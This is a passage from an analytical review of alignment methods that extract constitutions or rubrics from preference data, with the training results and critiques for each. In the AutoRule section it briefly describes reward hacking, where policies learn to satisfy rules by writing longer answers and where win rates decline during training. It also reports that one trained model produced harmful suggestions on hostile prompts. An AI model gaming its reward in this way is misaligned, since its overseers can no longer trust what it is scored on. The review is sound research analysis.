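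Bell and colleagues had 162 people check the judge's verdicts. Most annotators preferred the newly trained model in 85.3% of the comparisons checked, while the judge preferred it in 91.3%, so the reported win rates may be somewhat too high. The final answers were also about twice as long as those the original models wrote when prompted to critique and revise. The advantage over that method remained about the same when the researchers compared only answers of similar length.

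They also trained Olmo-3-7B with their own version of Constitutional AI. With the same principles in its prompt, this model lost to the reasoning version in 77.1% of comparisons. The test favours the reasoning model, because neither model had trained on those principles and only the reasoning model had practised applying new ones. Still, revising answers during training, as Constitutional AI does, was apparently not enough to prepare a model for unfamiliar principles.

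Small models can thus follow positive and fairly abstract principles, including requests for friendliness like the one that C3AI's models followed badly. So size alone is an unlikely cause of the adherence gap, and the relabelled answers, the lack of helpfulness data, or the judge are more likely causes. An important limit of this comparison is that the reasoning models had the principles in their prompts during the test, while C3AI's models had to rely on their training. The imitation run on GPT-4.1-mini did test adherence without the principles in the prompt, but OpenAI has not published that model's size.

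## Training on a constitution extracted from labels alone, and on one that adds people's stated reasons and values

In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) trained a model on principles that ICAI extracted from preference labels, whereas Kyrychenko and colleagues picked theirs from existing lists. Bell and colleagues trained a second model on principles from their own method, Grounded Constitutional AI, which also uses the reasons people gave for their choices and what people say they want from AI in general. The two models did equally well on standard benchmarks, but on hostile prompts the ICAI model made harmful suggestions more than three times as often.

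### What a label leaves open

Both constitutions draw on HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset in which annotators explained their choices in writing. In one conversation, the user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers politely ask for clarification. In the first, the model apologises for not speaking the language and asks the user to rephrase in English. The annotator preferred the second, which is longer, picks out the two unfamiliar words and asks for context.

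The annotator disliked the tone of the first answer, which seemed a little snarky, and found the request for English dismissive. Most people would guess from the label alone that the annotator liked the other answer's extra detail. A principle favouring detailed answers reproduces this label, so ICAI would count the pair as support for that principle. A policy trained on it would write longer requests for clarification, which could be just as snarky.

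Something similar seems to have happened across the whole dataset. These are the two constitutions, with the wording shortened (the order has no meaning):

| ICAI, from labels alone | Grounded Constitutional AI |
| --- | --- |
| Answer comprehensively and clearly | Be factual and accurate |
| Keep a clear, focused structure | Give nobody false or harmful information |
| Use paragraphs and elaborate | Be impartial and uphold ethical standards |
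| Give a detailed, well-explained answer | Be friendly, kind and respectful |
| Give detailed information on the topic | Give clear step-by-step instructions |
| Elaborate on what the user intends | Tell users about options and features |
| Answer the specific request directly | Match the requested style and tone |
| Be helpful and relevant | Put natural expression before rigid structure |
| Be polite, without oversimplifying | Portray subjects accurately and with balance |
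| Use engaging, explanatory language | Show intelligence and knowledge |

About half of ICAI's principles favor detail or elaboration, and none favors accuracy. The annotators' priorities were nearly the reverse. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that an answer's rated helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94 with its rated correctness and only 0.06 with its verbosity. Helpfulness ratings also track the annotators' preferences closely. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in two answers' helpfulness ratings and the annotators' choice between them.

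ICAI may have missed accuracy because factual errors are hard to detect. Annotators were instructed to search the internet when they were unsure of a fact, but the language model that proposes principles is given only the two answers, and it can detect an extra paragraph more easily than a wrong date. This was a single run, though, and another run on the same data might have produced a different list of principles.

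### How the grounded constitution gets its principles

Bell and colleagues distinguish contextual principles, which people form while using a model, from general principles, which they hold before seeing any answers. The grounded constitution is half contextual principles and half general ones.

For the contextual half, GPT-4.1-mini rewrites each annotator's reason as a principle that could apply elsewhere. The algorithm then clusters the candidates by similarity without fixing the number of clusters in advance, so an unusual principle can remain on its own. GPT-4.1 summarises the five candidates nearest the centre of each cluster, whereas ICAI picks one candidate at random. Finally, a judge model tests each summary on the labelled pairs. Its score is

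$$\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{relevant} + 9}$$

where "relevant" is the number of pairs to which the principle applies and "correct" is how many of those it gets right. The 9 penalises principles that rarely apply. With the invented counts for the tenant's deposit, the principle about practical steps scores 40/69, or 0.58, and the one about varying rules scores 11/21, or 0.52. ICAI's net votes put them in the same order, at +20 and +10. But if the second principle applied to 20 pairs and was right on 18, it would score 0.62 and come first here, while ICAI would still rank it second at +16. This scoring therefore gives a reliable but uncommon principle a better chance.

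The general half comes from PRISM, whose participants described, before talking to any model, the principles an AI should follow. GPT-4.1 splits each description into separate principles. The algorithm groups these by proportionally fair clustering, which reserves a cluster for any view that appears in enough statements (here, at least three), so that popular views don't crowd out the rest. Because the statements aren't tied to pairs of answers, the algorithm can't test how well they predict people's choices. It instead ranks the clusters by how similar their statements are, as a rough stand-in for consensus.

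Only half of the grounded constitution is therefore derived from preference data, and that half also uses the written reasons. Of the two constitutions, only the ICAI one shows what labels alone can supply.

The reasons help describe the annotators' choices, but they may not make a better training signal. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write out an annotator's reasons and then name the better answer. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, against 90.0 when they trained it only to name the better answer. An ordinary reward model, trained on how strongly annotators preferred one answer, scored 92.7. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model learns why an answer is better more effectively on its own than by imitating free-form explanations. They had only about 6,600 tasks, and caution that more structured reasons might change the result.

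### Two models trained by the same recipe

Bell and colleagues trained both models with a version of Constitutional AI that ends in DPO. The critique and revision stage used 2,000 prompts from ALERT, a collection designed to provoke unsafe answers. An instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote the revisions, and the base version learned to imitate them. This fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each of 4,000 ALERT prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini chose the answer that better fitted a randomly chosen principle. This left just under 4,000 pairs per constitution for DPO.

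The first four rows of the table are benchmark scores. The rest give the share of answers, across 100 ALERT prompts, in which the researchers found each feature.

| Measure | ICAI model | Grounded model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.1% | 62.4% |
| BBQ (social bias), all questions | 42.7% | 42.3% |
| BBQ, context leaves the answer open | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| BBQ, context settles the answer | 77.9% | 76.8% |
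| Harmful or violent suggestions | 37% | 11% |
| Steering the user away from harm | 37% | 75% |
| Raising ethical considerations | 16% | 42% |
| Misinformation | 7% | 0% |
| Discriminatory content | 6% | 0% |

The BBQ benchmark contains multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In half of them, the context doesn't contain the answer, so the correct option is that the answer is unknown. Both models chose this option less than 8% of the time, far below the one in three expected from random guessing. A principle in favour of impartiality made no visible difference.

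The gap in harmful suggestions is 26 percentage points. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.37 \times 0.63}{100} + \frac{0.11 \times 0.89}{100}} \approx 0.058$$

which gives a 95% interval of about 15 to 37 points. Both models answered the same prompts, so the exact width depends on how often they failed on the same ones, and the paper doesn't report this. Even in the least favourable case the interval would run from 13 to 39 points. The choice of prompts is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap. But there was only one training run per constitution, and the interval doesn't include the variation that a second run might show.

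The interval also doesn't account for errors in the researchers' tags. Bell and colleagues coded the answers themselves because they did not want to show crowdworkers such toxic material. They double-coded 32 of the 200 answers to agree on a set of themes, then divided up the rest. The paper reports no rate of agreement between coders and doesn't mention hiding which model wrote each answer. A coder who expected the grounded model to be safer might judge its borderline answers more leniently.

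The tagging of one published example looks doubtful. When asked for a fake news article about Samsung, the ICAI model wrote an article debunking a rumour about a waterproof phone. The researchers tagged this as misinformation, which is defensible because the model made up the rumour, but they also tagged it as a harmful or violent suggestion. Such errors would have to be common to matter, since about 16 of the ICAI model's 37 harmful answers would need to lose the tag before the interval reached zero.

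In another example, when asked for a fake story to ruin an actress's reputation, both models respond with the same four paragraphs, word for word. If this isn't a copying mistake in the paper, the two models still behaved very similarly on some prompts.

The ICAI constitution left safety out, and it may also have taught the model to comply with harmful requests. During the DPO stage, the judge saw two answers to a prompt designed to provoke harm and had to pick the one that "directly answers the user's specific request" or gives more detail. If one answer refused and the other complied, the principle favoured the one that complied, and each principle applied to roughly 400 pairs. The revision stage offered some protection because its prompt instructed the model to refuse unsafe requests whichever constitution was in use, but the judge's prompt contained no such instruction.

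Bell and colleagues don't report testing the model before DPO or training one without any principles, so it is unclear whether the ICAI constitution made the model more harmful, the grounded one made it less harmful, or both. The training and test prompts came from the same collection, and they don't say whether the two sets overlap.

They also trained no model on the raw HelpSteer2 labels. Wang and colleagues had already used them to train a much larger model with DPO, and its scores improved on two of three tests of helpfulness. Such a model would be a useful third entry in the table, but the comparison would need careful design. HelpSteer2 consists mostly of ordinary requests, while both constitutional models were trained on thousands of hostile ones, so a difference in safety could come from the prompts instead of the constitution.

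### Why safety hardly appears in the labels

Bell and colleagues argue that annotators comparing answers from a well-behaved model rarely have reason to think about safety. If both answers are harmless, harmlessness cannot explain the annotator's preference. A constitution extracted from those labels would therefore contain nothing about harm, even if the annotators care about it a great deal.

Coherence shows the same effect within Nvidia's own data. Stronger models wrote the answers for HelpSteer2 than for its predecessor, HelpSteer, and average coherence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 4. The correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50, which Wang and colleagues attribute to most answers now being coherent. People presumably valued coherence as much as before, but it explained less of what they chose.

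The way Nvidia built the dataset makes the effect stronger for safety. About 86% of the answers came from aligned versions of Nvidia's own models. Nvidia asked annotators to flag unsafe content and left it out of the released data. The guidelines for choosing between answers rank instruction following, correctness, formatting and clarity, but don't include safety. Nvidia also dropped about 10% of the samples because annotators disagreed too much. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that annotators often disagree about refusals on safety grounds, so this step probably removed some of the few pairs that did involve safety.

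Bell and colleagues compared the two sources by counting keywords. Words related to safety appear in 2.5% of the written reasons in HelpSteer2 and 10.7% of the PRISM statements. The figures are 0.7% and 11.5% for fairness, and 3.6% and 25.5% for tone. The exact percentages mean little because they depend on which words are counted. Words on the list for factual accuracy appear in 25% of HelpSteer2's reasons, whereas *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), using its own list for correctness, implies a share above 49%. People were also asked different questions, and somebody asked to name principles for AI is likely to mention fairness. But the gap on safety fits everything else known about how Nvidia collected the data.

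A constitution can therefore reproduce the labels well and still omit safety. Suppose that 2.5% of pairs turn on it, and that a constitution gets 75% of all other pairs right. If it also gets 75% of the safety pairs right, its reconstruction accuracy is 75%. If it has nothing to offer on safety and guesses, accuracy falls to 74.4%. Nobody would notice the difference in a test on a few hundred pairs, but a model trained on the constitution might behave quite differently when somebody asks for help with a crime. (Bell and colleagues don't report how well either of their constitutions predicts the labels.)

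This explanation concerns the data, so labels may still reveal safety concerns in other datasets. For example, Findeis and colleagues extracted useful principles from the harmless half of HH-RLHF.

It also leaves open what made the grounded model safer. That model's constitution differs from ICAI's in several ways, including the written reasons, value statements, clustering and scoring. The simplest explanation is that the constitution contains a principle against harmful information and another about ethical standards. With one of the ten principles drawn at random each time, these two would have guided about 400 of the 2,000 revisions and 800 of the 4,000 comparisons. The written reasons are an unlikely cause, because so few mention safety. Some of the other grounded principles, such as the one in favor of step-by-step instructions, could even make the model less safe.

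Two more training runs would help separate these explanations. One would use only principles drawn from the written reasons. The other would use ICAI's list, with two of its near-duplicates replaced by safety principles that a developer wrote quickly. If the second model were as safe as the grounded one, the benefit would come from including safety at all, and collecting reasons and values would need another justification.

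### What people thought of the two texts

Bell and colleagues also asked 101 people in the United States about the constitutions themselves. Of these, 51 compared the two complete lists, labeled A and B.

| Which constitution … | Grounded | ICAI | No preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| do you prefer personally? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| do you prefer for governing AI in the US? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| is better grounded morally? | 43 | 2 | 6 |
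| is more coherent? | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| could a diverse community better accept? | 25 | 10 | 16 |

When people explained their personal preference, the most common reason was accuracy, which 19 people mentioned. Across both questions about preference, all 70 explanations that cited safety, ethics or fairness as something to value were from people choosing the grounded constitution. In half of the 20 explanations for choosing the ICAI constitution, people expected it to produce more direct answers.

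The other 50 people each rated six individual principles, and their ratings did not show the same advantage. ICAI's principles scored slightly higher on all nine questions, but most of the differences were smaller than the margin of error. The clearest difference was on fairness, where ICAI's principles scored 4.33 out of 5, against 4.08.

The researchers conclude that a constitution's value depends on more than its individual principles. A simpler explanation may be that the ICAI list's main problems are repetition and omission. Few people would object to a principle that answers should be detailed and well explained, but someone who sees only that principle cannot know that several others are nearly the same, or that none mentions accuracy or harm.

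The ratings of single principles are also unreliable, because only about 15 people rated each one. For instance, upholding ethical standards without bias scored 3.53 for moral grounding, below the 4.20 for answering the user's request directly. Two tables in the appendix assign six of the principles to different constitutions, so some scores may be attached to the wrong principle. The two constitutions' averages for moral grounding differ by less than 0.1 whichever table is right.

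None of the 101 participants saw an answer from either model, so the surveys measure only approval of the texts. Approval is poor evidence that training on those rules works, though it may matter a good deal to whether a developer is entitled to impose them on millions of users. Participants cared most about accuracy and also cared about fairness, but the two models had the same scores on MMLU and BBQ, the benchmarks closest to those concerns. (MMLU tests what a model knows more than whether it makes things up.) The model trained on the preferred text clearly behaved more as participants wished only on safety. In C3AI, trained models followed some agreeable principles, such as the one about being friendly, less well than the baseline did.

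The survey also had no hand-written constitution for comparison. It shows that people prefer a list covering accuracy and ethics to one focused mostly on detail, but a thoughtful author could have written the preferred kind of list without any data.

### When annotators' choices are the right target

ICAI treats agreement with annotators as the goal. Whether that is the right goal depends on the annotators' role, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three.

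In the role Coyne calls extension, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. The designers may overrule the annotators at will, and the natural way to check the annotators' work is to compare their labels with the designers'. HelpSteer2 largely fits this role, since annotators worked from Nvidia's ranked criteria and the company's vendor removed people who often disagreed with the others. High reconstruction accuracy is a sensible target in this case, but a constitution extracted from the labels can at best recover rules the designers have already written down. Nvidia's four criteria would have made a shorter constitution than ICAI's, with correctness near the top, and Bell and colleagues could have trained another model on them with little extra work.

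Annotators may also supply evidence. If the question is whether a medication dose is correct, their labels are useful only as far as they know the answer, and a constitution that contradicts mistaken labels is better than one that reproduces them. If the question is what a community finds offensive, the goal is to estimate the spread of opinion. When 60% of people find a joke offensive and 40% do not, a constitution that reproduces the majority label leaves out the minority's view, and a dataset that drops contested pairs leaves out the question altogether. Coyne therefore advises against using agreement among annotators as a quality check in such cases.

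In the last role, authority, annotators decide because they represent the public, as a small legislature would. They must therefore be a random or representative group, and the developer must agree to be bound by their decisions. A constitution that only reproduces their choices between answers would not have their authority, because they never voted on its principles. Bell and colleagues make a similar point about their own method, and regard its output as a candidate for the people affected to discuss and ratify.

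Coyne warns developers against claiming one role while practising another. A company that presented the ICAI constitution as its users' values would do this, because the labels came from contractors following Nvidia's guidelines. He recommends separate procedures for separate questions. For example, designers might settle style, while a representative group decides how a model handles political controversy. Grounded Constitutional AI draws on different people for different kinds of principle, but it then samples at random from all ten principles with equal weight.

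All three roles assume that a label expresses a judgement, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that it always does in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They point to decades of survey research in which people gave answers without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. When they left out the most inconsistent annotators in an analysis of two datasets, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Consistency checks miss differences in how people understand the question, such as when one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean supportive.

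HelpSteer2 did not let annotators rate two valid answers as equally good, because Wang and colleagues wanted them to look closely at small differences. Some of the resulting labels probably reflect little preference. Asking for reasons doesn't fully solve this problem, since people can usually think of a reason for a forced choice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators some items again, in a later session or in different words, and giving less weight to responses that change. Developers could do this before extracting principles, and could also check whether annotators give the same reasons both times.

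## Experiments in which extracted rules improved the trained model

In several experiments, models trained with extracted rules have outperformed models trained without them. AutoRule adds its rules to an ordinary reward model trained on preference pairs. OpenRubrics replaces that reward model with a judge that labels the training pairs using written criteria. Other methods use principles to revise a model's answers and then train on the revisions.

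### From 256 explanations to 25 rules

Wang and Xiong drew 256 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, told the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 which answer in each pair had won, and asked it to explain why a user might have preferred it. Their method, AutoRule, extracts rules from the chain of thought that DeepSeek-R1 writes before its final reply. In a published example about what zoos teach the public, DeepSeek-R1 goes through each answer and then compares them in its chain of thought, while its final reply condenses this into short verdicts on clarity, coherence and tone.

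DeepSeek-R1 then listed the rules implied by each chain, having been told to write only rules that a judge could apply objectively. Merging typically cuts the combined list to 1–2% of its original length, and here it left 25 rules. On the question about the tenant's deposit, one rule would favour answers that give practical steps suited to the user's situation, and another would favour those that suggest professional advice where relevant. The rules on translation, code and fictional characters would not apply.

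Unlike ICAI, AutoRule doesn't drop rules that predict the labels badly. Wang and Xiong tested the rules separately on 1,024 UltraFeedback pairs, and individual rules matched the label on 66.6% to 85.5% of the pairs where they favoured one answer. These figures leave out ties, which makes them higher than reconstruction accuracy would be, so they aren't comparable with ICAI's results. UltraFeedback's labels come from a model. The team extracted another 20 rules from MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn questions with answers compared by human experts, and these rules matched the experts on 72.2% to 86.7% of pairs.

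The verifier was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When it judged the same answers 100 times with random sampling, an average of 84% of runs gave the more common verdict. Wang and Xiong consider this consistent enough to use as a reward, and they turned off random sampling during training.

### What the rules added to a learned reward

For the training experiment, the team first trained Llama-3-8B to imitate the preferred answers in UltraFeedback. They then trained a reward model on about 33,000 pairs and used it in every run. Only one run added the rules to this reward. In two of the baselines, the team tried to limit answer length through a penalty or more cautious training settings.

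AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10.

| Training | Win rate against starting model, UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | | 10.8% | 7.2% | 6.40 |
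| PPO | 67.6% | 15.2% | 11.1% | 7.09 |
| GRPO | 75.9% | 15.1% | 16.1% | 7.68 |
| GRPO, settings tuned for length | 75.9% | 16.8% | 16.8% | 7.40 |
| GRPO, length penalty | 76.1% | 16.2% | 12.5% | 7.29 |
| GRPO with AutoRule | 77.2% | 21.6% | 18.6% | 7.85 |

The paper's headline gain of 28.6% is a relative increase over the best baseline, from 16.8% to 21.6%, or 4.8 percentage points. Plain GRPO is the fairer comparison because it used the same settings as AutoRule, and AutoRule beat it by 6.5 points. On UltraFeedback's own prompts, the rules added only about one point.

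For MT-Bench, Wang and Xiong extracted rules from 40 of the benchmark's questions, trained a separate model with those rules, and tested it on the other 40. The second-turn score rose 6.1%, from 7.38 to 7.83, while the first-turn score fell from 7.98 to 7.88. All these results come from one training run per method, so it is unknown how much they would vary across runs.

Wang and Xiong also looked for reward hacking by training for two passes over the data and testing checkpoints on 128 examples. On UltraFeedback prompts, the win rates of plain GRPO and GRPO with a length penalty began to fall after step 52, while AutoRule's stayed high. The run with tuned settings didn't decline either, so rules were not the only way to prevent the fall. On AlpacaEval, AutoRule consistently led all the baselines and finished about 5 points ahead. The size of this lead is uncertain, because a win rate of 20%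 on 128 examples has a standard error of 3.5 points and every checkpoint was tested on the same small set.

The rules also make training slower, because the verifier checks every answer against all 25. One pass took 15 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4 hours for plain GRPO.

### Why the gain depended on conciseness

Wang and Xiong also trained one version without their hand-written condition that an answer must be concise to pass a rule, and another without either that condition or the tenfold scaling of the rule score. These are the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates against GPT-4 Turbo:

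| Version | Length-controlled | Uncorrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain GRPO, no rules | 15.1% | 16.1% |
| Full AutoRule | 21.6% | 18.6% |
| Rules taken from final replies, not reasoning | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| No conciseness condition | 16.5% | 21.6% |
| No conciseness condition, no scaling | 14.5% | 17.8% |

Without the conciseness condition, the rules raised the uncorrected win rate by 5.5 points but the length-controlled win rate by only 1.4. The policy had probably learned to satisfy more rules by writing longer responses. Conciseness alone doesn't explain the gain, since the length penalty reached only 16.2%. The gain seems to depend on both the extracted rules and the conciseness condition, which was not extracted.

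The arithmetic of GRPO helps explain why the condition was so powerful. GRPO gives each answer an advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to the same prompt. Wang and Xiong drew only two answers per prompt, so one reward is as far above the mean as the other is below it. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives +1 and −1 (±0.71 in some implementations), however close the rewards were. Leaving aside exact ties and the penalty for drift, all that matters is which answer got the higher reward. Subtracting 7.5 from the scaled rule score has no effect because it lowers both rewards equally.

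The rules therefore change what the policy learns only where they reverse the learned reward model's ranking. With scaling, each of the 25 rules is worth 10/25 = 0.4 points. Without scaling, each is worth 0.04, and the learned reward model's score determines nearly every comparison. This fits the last row of the table, where the length-controlled result is close to plain GRPO's.

Conciseness can outweigh any other single quality in the list. If ten of the rules apply to the deposit question, for example, an answer that omits the practical steps loses 0.4 points, but one that the verifier finds long-winded may fail all ten and lose 4.

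Yet of all 25 rules, the two extracted ones about brevity have the lowest agreement with the labels (67.4% and 66.6%). A filter that kept only the rules that best predict the labels would have removed these two first.

The results show that adding extracted rules to a reward model trained on the same preference data can help, but not that the rules could replace the reward model, because Wang and Xiong report no run with the rules alone and no DPO baseline. Some of the benefit may come from the verifier, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had been through Meta's alignment training, while the policy started from the version without it. A useful control would replace the 25 rules with a generic question to the same verifier, such as whether the answer is good and concise.

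### Rubrics that replace the learned reward

Global rules like AutoRule's have to cover every prompt, so many are irrelevant to any given one. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead derives a rubric for each prompt from a preference pair. A language model is given the prompt, both answers and the preference label, and writes two kinds of criteria. Hard rules restate explicit demands in the prompt, such as a word limit. Principles describe why the preferred answer was better, in terms general enough to apply elsewhere. Another model then compares the two answers using the rubric, and the team discards the rubric if that model's choice contradicts the label.

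Passing that test is easier than passing ICAI's, since a rubric only has to explain the pair it came from. Liu and colleagues used the rubrics as training data to fine-tune two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B. One learned to write a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other learned to choose between two answers under a rubric. For the tenant's question, the first model would write criteria before any answer existed. The second model is then less likely to prefer a fluent answer that ignores what the user asked for.

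The fine-tuned pair chose correctly 70.1% of the time on average across several reward-model benchmarks, compared with 57.7% for Qwen3-8B using the same two steps without this training. Part of the improvement may come from training the judge on labels rather than from the rubrics. In a test that better isolates the effect of the rubrics, a commercial judge model scored 64.9% without them and 71.3% with them.

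Liu and colleagues used the rubric judge in place of an ordinary reward model to label pairs of answers, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the labels with DPO. The table compares this run with DPO runs whose labels came from other sources. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as format or length, and InfoBench tests more open-ended ones. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure the quality of answers in general use, here with corrections for style or length.

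| Source of the DPO labels | IFEval | InfoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork, a learned reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, a learned reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| AI judge | 75.2 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| RLCF, an earlier checklist method | 78.6 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Rubric judge | 79.5 | 83.0 | 53.1 | 41.3 |

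The rubric judge did much better than the plain AI judge, which is some evidence that written criteria can improve the trained policy and not only the judge's accuracy. It also beat both learned reward models on IFEval, where they left the policy slightly worse than before. The results against Skywork were closer on general quality, where the rubric judge led by about 3 points on Arena-Hard and tied on AlpacaEval. In a medical experiment, DPO with a rubric judge raised the HealthBench score from 21.6 to 23.8, while two other reward models raised it to 22.5 and 22.7.

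Liu and colleagues took most of the baseline results from an earlier paper, so those runs may differ in more than their labels. The hard rules, which come from the prompt and require no preference data, may also account for much of the gain on IFEval. Training a policy with the hard rules alone would show how much the extracted principles contribute. Liu and colleagues also list a DPO baseline called UltraFeedback (74.6 on IFEval) but do not say whether it used that dataset's original labels, so it cannot replace a comparison with the raw data.

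A rubric can also be global and still replace the reward model. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, extracted one from only 70 preference pairs. For each pair, a language model proposes criteria and revises them until a judge using them picks the preferred answer, or until it runs out of attempts. The algorithm then selects a compact set by maximising the coding rate, which rewards variety:

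$$C(E_R, \varepsilon) = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\!\Big(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}\,E_R^{\top}E_R\Big)$$

R is the set of criteria, |R| their number, E_R the matrix of their embeddings, I the identity matrix, and ε a tolerance. If every embedding has length 1 and ε² is 0.5, a single criterion has a coding rate of ½ log 3, or 0.55. Adding a duplicate leaves the rate at 0.55, while adding a criterion with an unrelated meaning raises it to ½ log 4, or 0.69. The algorithm is therefore unlikely to pick both "be polite" and "be courteous". ICAI's ranking by net votes does not prevent such duplicates, and the ICAI constitution that Bell and colleagues trained on was repetitive. But the coding rate does not depend on the labels, so the selection favours criteria that differ from one another whether or not they predict well.

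With the finished rubric, Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, ahead of a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs (78.2%). Without any rubric it scored about 74.4%, so most of the accuracy came from its earlier training and the 70 pairs added 6.5 points. This qualifies Xie and colleagues' conclusion that preferences are highly compressible. The judge then labels answers to prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, for use as DPO data.

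*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train both the model that writes rubrics and the judge that applies them, rewarding them for matching the preference label. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies rubrics to multimodal generation. A judge that can process images uses the rubric to pick the better of two outputs, and the policy receives a fixed positive reward for the winner and a fixed negative reward for the loser. Like ICAI, both methods choose their criteria by how well those criteria reproduce preferences.

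### Principles found through a model's own mistakes

A different approach is to look for principles that help a model improve its answers. In *IterAlign*, an early example, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024) used no preference labels, only prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model answered a batch of prompts, GPT-3.5-turbo flagged the bad answers, and GPT-4 wrote principles addressing what was wrong with them. The model then revised its answers under those principles, and the team fine-tuned it on the revisions before starting the next batch. The early principles were general, such as not supporting harmful or illegal acts, while later ones addressed the remaining problems, including errors in arithmetic.

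Chen and colleagues applied the method to six Llama-2 and Vicuna models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The main test had 221 two-choice questions on harmlessness, helpfulness, honesty and other matters. With the largest set of hostile prompts, Vicuna-7B's overall accuracy rose from 75.1% to 81.4%, and its accuracy on harmlessness rose from 79.3% to 93.1%. The gains were smaller at 13 billion parameters. Vicuna-13B got only two more questions right, and Llama-2-13B-chat did not improve.

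Human ratings were more favourable. The share of satisfactory answers to questions about common misconceptions rose from 28% to 56% for Llama-2-13B-chat and from 29% to 44% for Vicuna-13B.

Chen and colleagues also report that IterAlign raised Llama-2-7B to 81.4%, above the 78.3% of Meta's chat version, which was trained on more than a million human annotations. The 81.4% looks like a mistake, because the four category scores in the same row imply 153 correct answers out of 221, or 69.2%, and 81.4% is also the score for the "other" category. The highest overall score for Llama-2-7B that is consistent with its category scores is 73.8%, which is below the chat model's. Chen and colleagues also didn't train a model on revisions made without principles, so their results can't separate the effect of the principles from that of revising and fine-tuning.

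*Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2025) comes closer to such a test. Three quarters of its prompts come from preference datasets, with the preferred answer as the target. The rest are factual questions with reference answers.

The model first drafts an answer. It then sees the target and names principles that would bring the draft closer to it, such as "directness". Next, it revises the draft under each principle without seeing the target, which keeps it from simply copying. The algorithm gives each revision a weight proportional to

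$$\max\big(0,\; f(y^2, y^G) - f(y^1, y^G)\big)$$

where y¹ is the draft, y² the revision, y^G the target, and f a measure of the words that two texts share in the same order. If the draft scores 0.30 and two revisions score 0.38 and 0.27, the first revision gets a positive weight and the second gets none. The model then learns to produce the whole sequence of draft, principle and revision, and the cycle starts again with new prompts.

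Unlike ICAI, this method keeps a principle only if it helps the policy move towards the preferred answer, so it would discard one that is useful only for comparing finished answers.

The team trained three models for four rounds, on 80,000 prompts in total. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Model | Before training | Trained on target answers | Trained on revisions only | Trained on principles and revisions | Same, with clustered principles |
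| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.9% | 26.4% | 31.8% | 33.4% | 34.9% |
| Granite-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.2% | 30.1% | 35.6% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.4% | 30.0% | 37.8% | 40.2% | 39.9% |

Imitating the target answers didn't help, perhaps because many of them came from weaker models than the ones being trained. That run lasted only one round. Imitating the revisions accounts for about 70% of the full method's gain. The remaining 1.6 to 2.8 points come from teaching the model to state a principle before it revises. Some of that gain may be due to the extra step of drafting and revising when the model answers, rather than to the content of the principles. The revisions in the comparison run came from the same discovery procedure, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of revising without any principle.

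In the last column, the algorithm groups similar principles and replaces each with the most central member of its group. This produces a constitution that people can read, with almost no loss in performance. By the fourth round, the constitutions had shrunk to about half their original size or less.

These models also followed their principles well. On prompts from IFEval, a judge preferred their answers to the original models' on the stated principle in 67.6% to 73.4% of comparisons, whereas the C3AI models averaged about 46%. The test is easier than C3AI's, though, because the trained model can pick a principle that fits the prompt. Ramji and colleagues did not compare their method with DPO on the preference pairs, and they did not use the rejected answers from those pairs.

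### Comparing the successes with the failures

The successful designs differ from C3AI and from the ICAI model of Bell and colleagues in several respects at once:

| Study | Principles | Answers used in training | Who or what judges them | Learned reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and Xiong | 25, the same for every prompt | the policy's current ones | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | kept, with rules added |
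| Liu and colleagues | a rubric for each prompt | fixed pairs | fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | replaced |
| Ramji and colleagues | chosen for each prompt | the policy's own, renewed each round | word overlap with the target | none |
| Chen and colleagues | written for each batch of failures | the policy's own, renewed each batch | GPT-3.5-turbo | none |
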